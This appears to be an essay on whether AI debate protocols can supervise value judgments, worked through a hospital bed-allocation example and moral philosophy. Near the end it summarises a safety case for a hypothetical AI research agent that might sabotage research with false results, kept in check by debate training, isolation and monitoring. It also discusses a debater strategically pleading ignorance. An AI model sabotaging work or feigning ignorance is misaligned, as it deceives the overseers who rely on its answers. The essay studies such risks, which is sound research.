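Work on supervising AI systems often assumes something like realism without arguing for it. In a research agenda on human supervision (AISI's *Cognitive Science*), the UK's AI Security Institute assumes that an AI system's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". It lists "moral blind spots" among the causes of systematic error in raters, next to limited attention and flawed reasoning. The assumption is harmless for a program that either runs or crashes, but for the bed it requires one of the accounts in the table to be right. Irving and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2018 when they asked whether a debate could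 talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". They conceded that someone could easily believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Researchers can sometimes show that a judge is wrong without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers who had advertised jobs, randomly giving each résumé a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knew which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Irving and Askell suggest repeating the test with a few steps of debate to see whether the bias shrinks. However, judges who know they are in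 an experiment may behave differently from the employers, who didn't know.

A hospital could test its judges in the same way by changing the patients' names. If the verdict changed, at least one verdict would be wrong. But the test relies on a moral judgment that almost everyone already shares, that names are irrelevant. It can't settle whether age matters, because some people think age is as irrelevant as a name and others think it matters as much as the chance of survival.

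### What a better-informed judge would say

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), defined right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imaginary person who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. David Lewis set a less demanding condition in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Roughly, something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

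Such a judge can be called H\*, to distinguish her from H, the ordinary person who judges debates. L is the set of cases in which H\* would say "yes". Like an oracle, H\* is right by definition, but H can be wrong. Hospital staff could give H more facts and more time to think, to try to bring her closer to H\*. If she then changed her mind, one of her two verdicts must differ from H\*'s, but nobody could be sure that it was the first.

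Irving and Askell propose training AI systems towards the answer a person would give if she knew about her biases, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as she liked. They count this as the right answer. They start from what people want, but a person's immediate answer may be poor. She may be biased, or lack the knowledge to decide, say, whether an injury was due to malpractice, which takes both medicine and law. The question may also need more thought than anyone can give it, as designing the best transit system for a city does. Irving and Askell leave open whether some actions are good in an objective sense that most people might fail to recognise, because that sense "is not yet available as a target for AI training".

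They call this reflective equilibrium, but philosophers usually use that term for the search for coherence described below, and this idea is closer to Firth's and Lewis's accounts. They doubt that their version is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

Debate is supposed to approximate the target. The training process asks a judge whether she prefers A or B after hearing arguments, instead of asking her straight away. She might start by favouring the younger patient, change her mind when Bob points out that the older one is more likely to survive, and change it back when Alice replies that the younger one would probably live for decades longer. Her final preference is the training signal. Her values don't have to be consistent for this to work, because people who rely on intuition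 and emotion can still respond to arguments. However, if her values are inconsistent enough, there may be no fact about what she would conclude in the end, and so no set L for the debate to match.

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias will reach better answers, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reach worse ones. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability, but they call this "only intuition" and say that the threshold may vary from question to question. To find out whether people are above it, they recommend starting with questions that have known answers and checking whether good judges in one field are also good in others.

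They also expect some disagreements between individuals and between cultures to survive any amount of reflection. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they want the AI system to notice, and then either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the matter to further human discussion. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but they give the exception of a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve left or right. The hospital is another exception, because leaving the bed empty is the one choice that nearly everyone would call wrong. The system could still hand the decision back to the doctors, but they would then have to reach an answer some other way.

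### Why improve the judge?

David Enoch objected in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that accounts like Firth's and Lewis's can't justify their improvements to the judge. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace her watch's old battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Likewise, if a judge's reactions make an answer correct, it is unclear why well-informed reactions should count for more. The natural explanation is that informed people are better at detecting the right answer, but then the right answer must be independent of their reactions, as realists believe. Sobel (2009) sets out this objection and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*.

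Enoch concludes that accounts that base value on people's desires face a dilemma. They have a clear reason to rely on people's actual desires, but people often want things that turn out badly for them. Relying on improved desires gives more plausible results, but only because philosophers have adjusted the account to produce them.

In terms of oracles, the objection is that if a judge's verdicts define who should get the bed, replacing her with a better-informed judge changes the problem being solved rather than correcting an error. Someone then has to explain why the new problem is the one that matters.

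Sobel answers that information gives the judge an accurate picture of what she is choosing. To find out which ice cream she likes best, a careful taster would clean her palate between samples, make sure that she was equally hungry each time and vary the order. She doesn't need to know her favourite flavour beforehand, or believe that one flavour is best regardless of her tastes. These precautions only ensure that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Sobel argues that, similarly, a desire based on false beliefs about an option is really a desire for the option as the person imagines it.

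In terms of oracles, Sobel's improvements correct the question without changing the oracle. Suppose a judge gives the bed to the older patient because she thinks he would recover fully, when in fact he would need a ventilator for the rest of his life. She has in effect answered a question about a different patient. An opponent in a debate can point out this sort of mistake, so Sobel's argument also gives a reason to listen to debates about values.

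But Sobel's reason for correcting judges doesn't support every improvement equally well. The younger patient's mother might understand both outcomes perfectly and still favour her daughter. Firth would discount her verdict because she isn't impartial, but Sobel's reason doesn't apply to her because she isn't mistaken about either patient. Sobel's case concerns what is good for a person, though he believes it extends to reasons for action. A fair choice between two people seems to need something more, and if the extra requirement is that judges must be impartial, that is already a moral claim.

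Full information may also be impossible. Sobel argued in earlier work that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses by experience, because after one of them the next is no longer a first. Similarly, no one can experience both dying at 30 and dying at 70.

Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again argues that these theories rarely let all of our actual responses count. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in such a theory. He thinks the core idea of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

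Enoch allowed one exception, for philosophers who want to replace ordinary thinking about value rather than describe it. Irving and Askell are in a similar position, because they are choosing a target for training and don't claim to explain what people mean by "good". The objection is therefore weaker against their proposal than against Firth's theory, but they still have to defend their choice of target.

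### Which improved judge?

Even if improving the judge makes sense, there may be many ways to do it. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that you should value what an idealised version of you would value. He had regarded something like this as his best guess about ethics, but he names circularity, indeterminacy and passivity as problems with it.

The view is circular because someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. Whether a doctor would judge better with more compassion or with more detachment is itself a value question. She can't settle it by appealing to her idealised self without first knowing whether that self is more compassionate or more detached.

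The problem of indeterminacy is that different ways of deliberating may lead to different verdicts. Suppose a judge is to hear ten arguments about the bed, which can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The phrase "what she would say after hearing all the arguments" picks out an answer only if she would reach the same verdict in every order. Alice could claim that the judge would say "yes" whatever the order, and Bob could refute her by naming an order that leads to "no". But a person can hear an argument for the first time only once, so a human judge could never test Bob's order after trying another. A language model can start afresh each time, so testing Bob's order is practical with a model judge.

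The view encourages passivity because it suggests that a person's values already exist in the self she would become, and that she only has to find out what they are. Carlsmith thinks that at some point she has to choose. He writes in his summary, "You have to actively create yourself, often in the here and now." A doctor who wonders what her wiser self would do with the bed might imagine several wise selves who disagree, and she would have to decide which to follow.

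He keeps only a modest part of the view. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose to give weight to what various imagined advisers would say. He thinks this doesn't amount to an authoritative standard unless some strong assumptions about the world are true, such as that all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions.

Someone could reply that a person's judgment can improve in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. A tired doctor would rather decide after a night's sleep, and once rested she might want a second opinion. Nobody needs a complete theory of the ideal judge to see that these are improvements. The reply is strongest for the early steps, which correct obvious faults. Later steps are more contentious because each may strengthen some of the doctor's concerns at the expense of others. Even if she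 approves every step, her final judgment can depend on the order in which she takes them.

Another reply is that reflection is the best policy whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, a rested and informed doctor is more likely to find them, and if there aren't, her considered verdict is the best she can hope for. This is a good reason to prefer her considered verdict to her first one, but it doesn't show that the considered verdict is correct or how much more reflection would be enough.

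### Whatever a fair procedure yields

Hospitals sometimes avoid the question of who deserves a bed by following a rule, such as first come, first served. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard and a procedure certain to meet it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece, the shares will be equal. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no certain way to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a careful trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people place fair bets and nobody cheats, the result is fair, whoever ends up with the money.

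The first two have counterparts in the theory of checking. Dividing the cake resembles a proof system that never makes a mistake, and a trial resembles a verifier with a known kind of error. In both cases the problem exists before the procedure, which either solves it or doesn't. With pure procedural justice, the procedure defines the problem, because L is the set of cases in which the procedure gave "yes". Suppose the hospital tosses a coin for the bed. Before the toss there is no correct answer, and afterwards the winner is the right person to have it. No one could show that the coin gave the wrong answer, though someone could show that it was biased or that the doctor ignored the result.

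If a hospital adopted AI debate as its fair procedure, every verdict would be correct by definition as long as everyone followed the rules, even if the judge always sided with Alice. The hospital would therefore learn nothing new about its verdicts from a proof that the debate is sound. It would need to know whether the procedure is fair, but that is another value question, and the hospital can't use the procedure to answer it without assuming that the procedure is fair. In Carro and colleagues' moral debates, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second, and few patients would accept that as a fair way to allocate a bed.

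Rawls also insisted that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody can collect on a bet that never took place by showing that they would have won it. This is a problem for AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because a user can skip the debate after training and take the opening answer. If a debate only helps to find an answer that is correct anyway, users can skip it once the system is reliable. But if the debate is what gives the answer its authority, it has to take place, even when the opening answer accurately predicts the outcome.

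A pure procedure seems most reasonable when the claims are about equal. Few people would toss a coin if one patient had a 90% chance of surviving and the other 5%. A hospital might compare prospects first and use a lottery only for close cases, but then it needs another standard for deciding which cases are close.

Local custom can also help determine which answer is correct. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The correct response may be to return at least half in one community, but it might be different elsewhere. Researchers could find out by asking earlier players what someone in that position should do. If the rules for intensive care are also a matter of local agreement, a rater from another country could answer sincerely and reason well but apply the rules of their own country.

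### The most coherent set of judgments and principles

Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" mainly for a method in which a person starts with her judgments about a subject and looks for principles that organise them. Where judgments and principles conflict, she revises one or the other, going back and forth until they fit. According to Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics.

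Suppose a doctor on the hospital's ethics committee starts with four judgments:

1. The 30-year-old with a 50% chance should get the bed before the 70-year-old with a 60% chance.
2. Of two 30-year-olds, the one with a 60% chance should get it before the one with a 50% chance.
3. If the 70-year-old were already in the bed, he should not have to give it up to the 30-year-old.
4. The 70-year-old should get it before a 40-year-old with a 5% chance.

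One principle she might try is to save as many expected years of life as possible. If the 30-year-old would live for another 50 years and the 70-year-old for another 15, the bed is worth 25 expected years to her and 9 to him. Another principle is to choose whoever is most likely to survive. Neither fits everything she believes:

| Principles | Judgment she has to give up | Who gets the last bed |
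|---|---|---|
| Save the most expected years of life | 3 | the younger patient |
| Choose the patient most likely to survive | 1 | the older patient |
| Save the most expected years, but never take a bed from a patient who has one | none | the younger patient |

Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a formal model that a computer can run. The model represents a person's commitments and a theory, and revises each in turn. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the process balances three aims that can conflict. The theory should account for the commitments, it should be systematic, and the commitments should stay faithful to the person's initial ones.

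A much simpler scoring rule shows what the balance involves. Suppose the doctor counts one penalty point for each judgment she gives up and half a point for each principle after the first. The two-principle position then has the lowest penalty, half a point, and the younger patient gets the bed. If each extra principle adds two points instead, the two single-principle positions tie at one point each, and they favour different patients. So the answer depends on how much weight simplicity gets, and at some weights there is no single answer.

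Once someone has fixed the scoring rule and the starting judgments, though, the question becomes a search problem, possibly a large one. With 20 sentences that the doctor can accept, reject or leave open, there are about 3.5 billion possible sets of judgments. If her principles come from the same list, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of judgments and principles.

Debate works well for finding the set of judgments and principles that scores best. Alice proposes a set, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares their scores. This debate has the same form as the one about where to go on vacation, and two statements are enough if the judge can work out the scores herself. If it is hard to tell what a principle implies, the debaters can argue about that next. Bob can show that Alice is wrong without appealing to moral facts or an ideal observer, because he only needs to produce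 a set that scores better.

A person who revises step by step, however, can get stuck. In Beisbart and colleagues' model the process always stops, but not necessarily at the best position. Suppose the doctor first thinks of choosing whoever is most likely to survive. She gives up judgment 1 to fit the principle, which then explains everything she believes, so she has no reason to look further. Under the half-point rule she has stopped at a score of one, although a better position scores half a point. An opponent in a debate could point out that position. Computer experiments can measure how often the process gets stuck like this. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) uses such experiments to test formal models of the method.

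The best-scoring position may still be a bad one. Beisbart and colleagues find that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments, but a model that contains only commitments, theories and the logical links between them can't be used to check either against independent moral facts. Someone who starts out believing that old people's lives don't matter can build a simple, coherent theory around that belief, and the demand for faithfulness counts against giving the belief up. A realist would say this person has made a mistake, but on the coherence account the mistake is hard to identify.

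People also start from different judgments, so each has a different search problem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled communities and found that it was "surprisingly difficult" for them to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was certain to reach one individually. Two members of the hospital's committee could therefore each hold the most coherent view available to them and still disagree about the bed. A debate could show either of them that their own view could be improved. If neither view could be, the committee would have to decide by a vote or some other procedure.

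## Whether moral judgments can do the judge's work

If one of these accounts is right, there is a correct answer to who should get the last bed. But a judge's acceptance of an answer shows that it is correct only if the other three conditions also hold: the leaf judgments are reliable, the rule for combining them is correct, and refutation is feasible.

### Judgments that go round in a circle

Add a third patient to the hospital's choice:

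| Patient | Age | Chance of surviving with the bed | Hours waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 4 |
| B | 50 | 70% | 2 |
| C | 70 | 60% | 6 |

The judge thinks that youth, a better chance of survival and a longer wait all count in a patient's favour. Between any two patients, she chooses the one who is ahead on two of the three. She prefers A to B because A is younger and has waited longer. She prefers B to C because B is younger and more likely to survive. But she also prefers C to A because C is more likely to survive and has waited longer. Each choice is easy to defend, but together they form a cycle.

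In the debate about vacations, two statements were enough to find the best destination, because any other answer lost to a better one. Here, if Alice names A, Bob names C. If she names B, he names A, and if she names C, he names B. Bob wins every time. Alice needs it to be true that

there is an x such that for every y, the judge does not prefer y to x,

and no patient meets this condition. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. The debate has correctly answered the question "Is there a patient whom this judge would never pass over for another?", and the answer is "no". But the hospital asked who should get the bed, and the debate has rejected every answer to that question, including the correct one.

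Training on these verdicts would teach Alice nothing about who should get the bed. She loses to a perfect opponent whichever patient she names, and against an imperfect one she would learn to name the patient whose rival Bob most often overlooks. If both debaters have to name a patient at the same time, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the best strategy for each is to choose among the three patients at random, with equal probability. A user who skipped the debate and took the opening answer would then get a random patient.

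The hospital could try a knockout, in which the judge compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third:

| First comparison | Winner | Who sits out | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The patient left out of the first comparison always gets the bed, so whoever sets the order chooses the patient. In every debate with fixed rules, one side can force a win, but with a judge like this one, which side that is depends on the rules rather than on who should get the bed.

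The number of statements can matter in the same way. Suppose the rules let the debaters take turns naming a patient whom the judge prefers to the last one named. Whoever speaks last wins, so Bob wins a debate of four statements and Alice wins a debate of five. Irving and colleagues prevent this with a rule that a debater who switches to a new answer loses. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate isn't working. This test would reveal the circular preferences even if nobody knew who should get the bed.

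The circle in the judge's preferences wouldn't matter if she preferred a fourth patient to all three, because Alice could name that patient and win. The judge could also avoid circles by giving each patient a single score, such as the number of years of life the bed would be expected to save. Scores can't form a circle, because numbers have an order. But someone would have to choose what to score, and that is another value question.

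According to Lechner and colleagues, research on supervising AI systems usually assumes that a function encodes people's true preferences, and that this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. A function gives one answer to each question, but this judge gives three answers about which patient she prefers, depending on the order of the comparisons. There is therefore no function to compute until someone chooses an order or a score.

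### Judgments that change with the wording

The judge in this example at least gives the same answer every time she compares the same two patients. Real judgments may also depend on the wording. A judge might feel differently about a 60% chance of surviving than about a 40% chance of dying, although the two are the same.

Carro and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their moral debates. They had to drop 155 of their 300 questions because at least one of four models changed its answer when the wording changed. If the models wavered independently, each changing its answer on about one question in six would account for this result. These were models, not people, and many of the questions were deliberately difficult. Still, a skilled debater would have many chances to exploit a judge who wavers on one moral question in six.

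Debate lets the other side reword the question too. If Alice speaks only of the 40% who die, Bob can mention the 60% who survive, and the judge can consider both descriptions together. This should help when the two descriptions are obviously equivalent. It helps less when the choice of description is part of the dispute. Turning off a ventilator could be "killing" or "letting die", and the judge's verdict may depend on which description she accepts. The debaters would then have to argue about the difference between killing and letting die, which is no easier than the original question.

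Another reply is to ask the judge the same question in several ways and use only the answers that don't change, as Carro and colleagues did. The remaining judgments are more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because someone with a firm prejudice gives the same answer however the question is worded.

### When careful judgments conflict

The hospital judge's judgments went in a circle because she counted considerations without asking how much each one mattered. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, gives reason to doubt that a more careful judge would be consistent.

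Suppose we could measure how well a life goes on a scale where zero means that it is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. Compare three possible populations:

| Population | People and how well their lives go | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | the same 1,000 at 101, and 99,000 others at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Large | all 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

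Mixed seems better than Small because the original thousand are all slightly better off and the additional people have lives that are worth living, if only just. Large seems better than Mixed because the same 100,000 people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If both judgments are right, Large should be better than Small. But many people think a thousand excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, so they judge that Small is better than Large.

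This is a variant of the philosopher Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. All three judgments in the example are considered ones, and a person can think about them for years and still find each one convincing.

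Philosophers have turned arguments of this kind into theorems. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proves that any theory that ranks outcomes by people's welfare alone and satisfies three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive consequences. The conditions in theorems like this tend to sound undemanding. Two examples from *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* are that a future is better if everyone in it is better off, and that it is better to create happy people than unhappy ones.

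Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion would not avoid the problem, because Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a theorem whose conditions are weaker than a ban on that conclusion. He takes such results to suggest that our considered beliefs about populations are inconsistent. His theorems assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Some philosophers deny this, but others have restated the theorems for risky choices, where the proofs don't need the assumption.

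A debate before a judge with these beliefs can go wrong even if she never contradicts herself within a single debate. Suppose Alice claims that Large is better than Small, arguing that Large is better than Mixed and Mixed is better than Small. Whichever step Bob picks, the judge checks it and agrees with Alice, so Alice wins. In another debate, Alice claims that Small is better than Large and has the judge check this directly. The judge agrees again. The protocol has now accepted a claim and its opposite, even though all the judge's answers were sincere and stable.

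The theorems concern populations of different sizes, so they don't show that moral judgments conflict everywhere. The hospital is choosing between people who already exist. Nearly everyone would give the bed to a patient with a 90% chance over an otherwise similar one with a 5% chance, and no known chain of plausible steps leads to the opposite answer. Many everyday value questions may be like this. But a judge can't tell from her own confidence which questions are free of such conflicts, since people feel sure that Small is better than Large until someone shows them Mixed.

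### Reasons that change with the context

A debate needs a rule for combining small judgments into a conclusion. In the example of the three patients, the rule was that being ahead on two of the three points is enough. A more refined rule would give each consideration a weight and add up the weights. Debate works well when the rule is a sum, but Irving and colleagues were unsure about considerations that combine in other ways.

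Moral holists believe that moral considerations do combine in other ways. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends this view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no longer a reason at all if you discover that they had stolen the book from the library.

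The same could be true of waiting. Patient C has waited longest, which seems to give him a claim to the bed. His claim may be stronger than the six hours suggest if he waited because staff lost his file, but the wait may give him no claim if he spent most of it with a mild illness that became critical only in the last few minutes.

A fixed rule that allowed for every such possibility could be enormous. If ten yes-or-no facts bear on the choice and each has a constant weight, ten weights are enough. But if how much each fact counts can depend on all the others, the rule may need a separate entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 20 facts, there are more than a million combinations. Nobody could write out the rule in advance, and the judge could not check that it was correct.

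The best reply is that the debaters can argue about the context. Alice says that C should get the bed because he has waited longest. Bob says that the wait doesn't count, because C was only mildly ill for most of it. Alice can answer that staff had ignored his symptoms, and Bob can dispute that. A game of alternating statements can handle exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, without anyone having to write down the whole rule. Such a debate can also remove a conflict. If Bob is right about C's wait, C is ahead of A only in his chance of survival, while A is ahead in age. The judge then no longer prefers C to A, which breaks the circle of preferences and lets Alice defend A.

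Some holists might also overestimate how much reasons depend on context. Perhaps "he waited longest" is an incomplete description of a reason, and the full description is "he waited longest while critically ill". If the full description always counts in the patient's favour, there is a fixed rule, and the debate is a way of finding the relevant part of it.

This reply creates a problem for debate, however, which is useful because it breaks a large question into small ones that a person can answer separately. If the force of C's wait depends on everything else about the case, the judge has to take in the whole case to answer the debate's last question, "Does his wait count, given all of this?" And if any one of 20 contextual facts could reverse the conclusion, the argument is as fragile as one with 20 steps that must all be right. The protocols that require stable arguments would reject it.

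A related problem arises when a word changes meaning from one small question to the next. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that someone could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that an invalid argument looks valid. Many moral words can be used this way. Alice might say that the bed should go to the patient in greatest need, and that A has the greatest need. The judge accepts the first claim because she takes "need" to mean being close to death, and accepts the second because she takes it to mean having the most to gain. The two claims therefore don't show that A should get the bed.

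Bob has a good defence here if he can ask a copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the rest of the exchange, what "need" means in each claim. Prover-estimator debate has no such step, but Buhl and colleagues hope future protocols will combine it with this kind of questioning.

### What counts as a refutation

Irving and colleagues informally tested debate with a game about pictures of cats and dogs. Only the debaters can see the picture, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says the picture shows a cat and a certain spot is its green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play.

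A moral debate has nothing like the pixel. Suppose Alice claims that the best population is the one with the highest total welfare. Bob replies that Large would then be better than Small, which he finds absurd, so he thinks he has refuted her. Alice agrees that this follows from her claim, but says he has discovered a surprising truth. She concludes that Large is better and he concludes that total welfare isn't all that matters, and neither has made a logical mistake.

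Philosophers disagree in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the conclusion, including accepting it, accepting that no satisfactory theory exists, and giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For someone who gives up transitivity, a circle of preferences isn't a contradiction, so pointing one out doesn't refute their view.

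Knutsson rejects the common view that population ethics is exceptionally difficult and that every theory in it has counter-intuitive implications. He thinks people disagree about which theories are satisfactory mainly because their judgments, intuitions and background ideas differ. For example, some people believe that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and that a satisfactory theory must allow for this. Someone who doesn't believe this will reject the conditions that depend on it, and won't see the paradox that others see.

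Scientists face a similar difficulty when an observation contradicts a theory, because either the theory or the instrument could be wrong and they can't work out which from logic alone. But they can usually test the instrument on something whose properties they already know, whereas people can test a moral intuition only against other intuitions. If several of those conflict with it, that is some evidence against it, but the evidence is weaker if they share a source.

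The debaters and the judge could also agree beforehand on what counts as a refutation. For instance, a principle might fail if it recommends something that at least 95% of a large panel would reject. Bob's task would then be well defined and often feasible, because many simple principles would fail quickly. For example, "Always give the bed to the younger patient" would require the hospital to prefer a 69-year-old with a 1% chance of surviving to a 70-year-old with a 90% chance. This test eliminates principles that almost nobody could accept on reflection, but it can't establish that a surviving principle is correct. It would also eliminate a correct principle that nearly everyone found repellent.

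### What a debate can still check

Even when the judge can't settle a value question, parts of it may meet all four conditions. The easiest parts to check are its factual premises. The principle of saving the most expected years of life favoured the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, by 25 years to 9. Bob may say that the younger patient's illness would shorten her life even if she survived. That would change the verdict only if she would live less than 18 more years, because 18 years at her 50% chance of surviving equal 9 expected years. So the debaters need only settle whether she would live that long, and they can use medical records to do so, at least in principle.

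A debate can also check conditional claims, of the form "if you hold X, you are committed to Y". When the doctor tried saving the most expected years as her only principle, she was committed to taking a bed from a patient who already had one, whether or not she liked the result. Such claims can be as certain as mathematics when the principles are precise enough. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas puts Arrhenius's results in this form, with each theorem showing that certain conditions imply some version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The first theorem needs only two conditions. In principle, a program such as Lean could check its proof, but not whether we should accept the conditions.

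Conditional claims can also be about whether a set of rules is workable. Suppose Alice claims that two hospital rules never conflict. Bob can refute her by describing one patient for whom they do, and the judge only has to apply both rules to that patient. If the rules are "first come, first served" and "choose whoever is most likely to survive", a conflict is easy to find. For a long policy with many exceptions, finding one may be hard, but checking it is still quick.

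Third, Bob can show the judge that her own judgments conflict by quoting only a few of them. Suppose she has a preference between any two options. If her preferences contain a circle of any length, they also contain a circle of three. Take the shortest circle and suppose it has more than three options, with A preferred to B and B to C. If she prefers C to A, those three form a shorter circle. If she prefers A to C, leaving out B gives a shorter circle. Either way, the original circle was not the shortest. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, but Bob has to quote only three of the judge's preferences.

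If the judge accepts transitivity, this shows her that something is wrong with her preferences, but not which one to change. In the hospital example, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she reverses her preference for C over A, the bed goes to A. If she reverses her preference for A over B, it goes to B, and if she reverses her preference for B over C, it goes to C.

Finally, a debater can argue that the question is undecided. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can justify it. In the vacation example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with every advantage of Alaska and that none of them offsets.

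With the three patients, the justification can be exact. Alice says that the judge's preferences don't single out anyone. Bob can try to refute her by naming a patient and claiming that the judge prefers no one else to that patient, and Alice can reply by naming someone the judge does prefer. This is the earlier debate with the roles reversed, so Alice can defend her admission exactly when she could not have defended any patient. A successful defense shows only that the judge's preferences don't decide the question, which may still have a correct answer.

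Admissions of this kind need a limit. Irving and colleagues point out that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if the system pleaded ignorance about everything. They might not notice if it pleaded ignorance on a particular question it could have answered and Bob failed to show that it could. Pleading ignorance is more tempting on value questions, because there is something to be said on both sides of almost all of them. A hospital that learns the question is undecided still has a bed to fill, so it would need a lottery or some other fair procedure.

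### Leaving value judgments out

Debate researchers have mostly put off dealing with these difficulties. In 2018, Irving and colleagues understood why people might doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, and they put experiments on value judgments second on their list of future work. They believed that researchers could start with questions of fairness and bias before AI systems could hold a general conversation.

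Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, went further in 2025 by excluding such questions altogether. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. Theirs covers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

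The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions that might each take a person 5 to 15 days to answer, and after a fixed period it sends back something like a research paper. Developers train it through debate before and during this work. The argument in the sketch is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that this will remain true while the agent is in use, and that a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster in this setting.

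The questions are about AI research, such as which rule to use for storing the context of a task, and exclude any that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". Buhl and colleagues limited the agent's work to these questions because they expect people to have less systematic bias on them. They think moral and emotional biases are probably rarer in AI research than elsewhere, though people will still make mistakes in reasoning. Even so, they expect getting good judgments from people to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

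Nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, so the argument that they are correct depends on showing that M, the slow process that debate speeds up, gives mostly true results. In mathematics, developers could compare people's judgments with known answers. In other subjects, they could only check that the judgments look reasonable and show no known bias, and accuracy in mathematics might not carry over.

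For a value question, that last gap would cover the whole case, because no one could test whether M's results were true, and people disagree about which judgments look reasonable. The argument that a few errors do little harm would also be weaker. If the judges shared a mistaken view about age, the system would make the same mistake about every elderly patient. Leaving value questions out is therefore sensible for a safety case that has to be convincing, but it doesn't show that debate fails on them.

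The line between factual questions and value questions may be hard to draw in practice. The sketch also includes a second copy of the system that talks to the developers and helps them set priorities among research directions. The right priorities depend partly on facts, such as how likely each direction is to succeed, and partly on what the developers value, such as how much delay they would accept for a safer system. Developers would monitor the conversations to keep the questions within bounds, but someone would have to recognise when a technical question involves a value judgment.

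UK AISI's post presenting the sketch suggests a more flexible approach, in which future protocols might let debaters block claims that people are probably biased about. If Bob could block any contested moral claim, an answer that depended on one would fail, while answers based on facts, logic and widely shared judgments would survive. This would draw the boundary within each debate, where Bob has a reason to look for hidden value judgments. However, he could also block correct moral claims that were controversial, so the system would lean towards answers that nobody would object to.

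Others doubt that safety cases of this kind are the right approach to any question. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), research on alignment safety cases has borrowed the name from safety-critical industries but moved away from their practice. In those industries, a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life and helps engineers reduce hazards as they design it. Alignment safety cases mostly aim to justify a system after developers have built it. On that view, excluding value questions at the end comes too late, because decisions about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable shape the design from the start.

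### Whether honesty carries over

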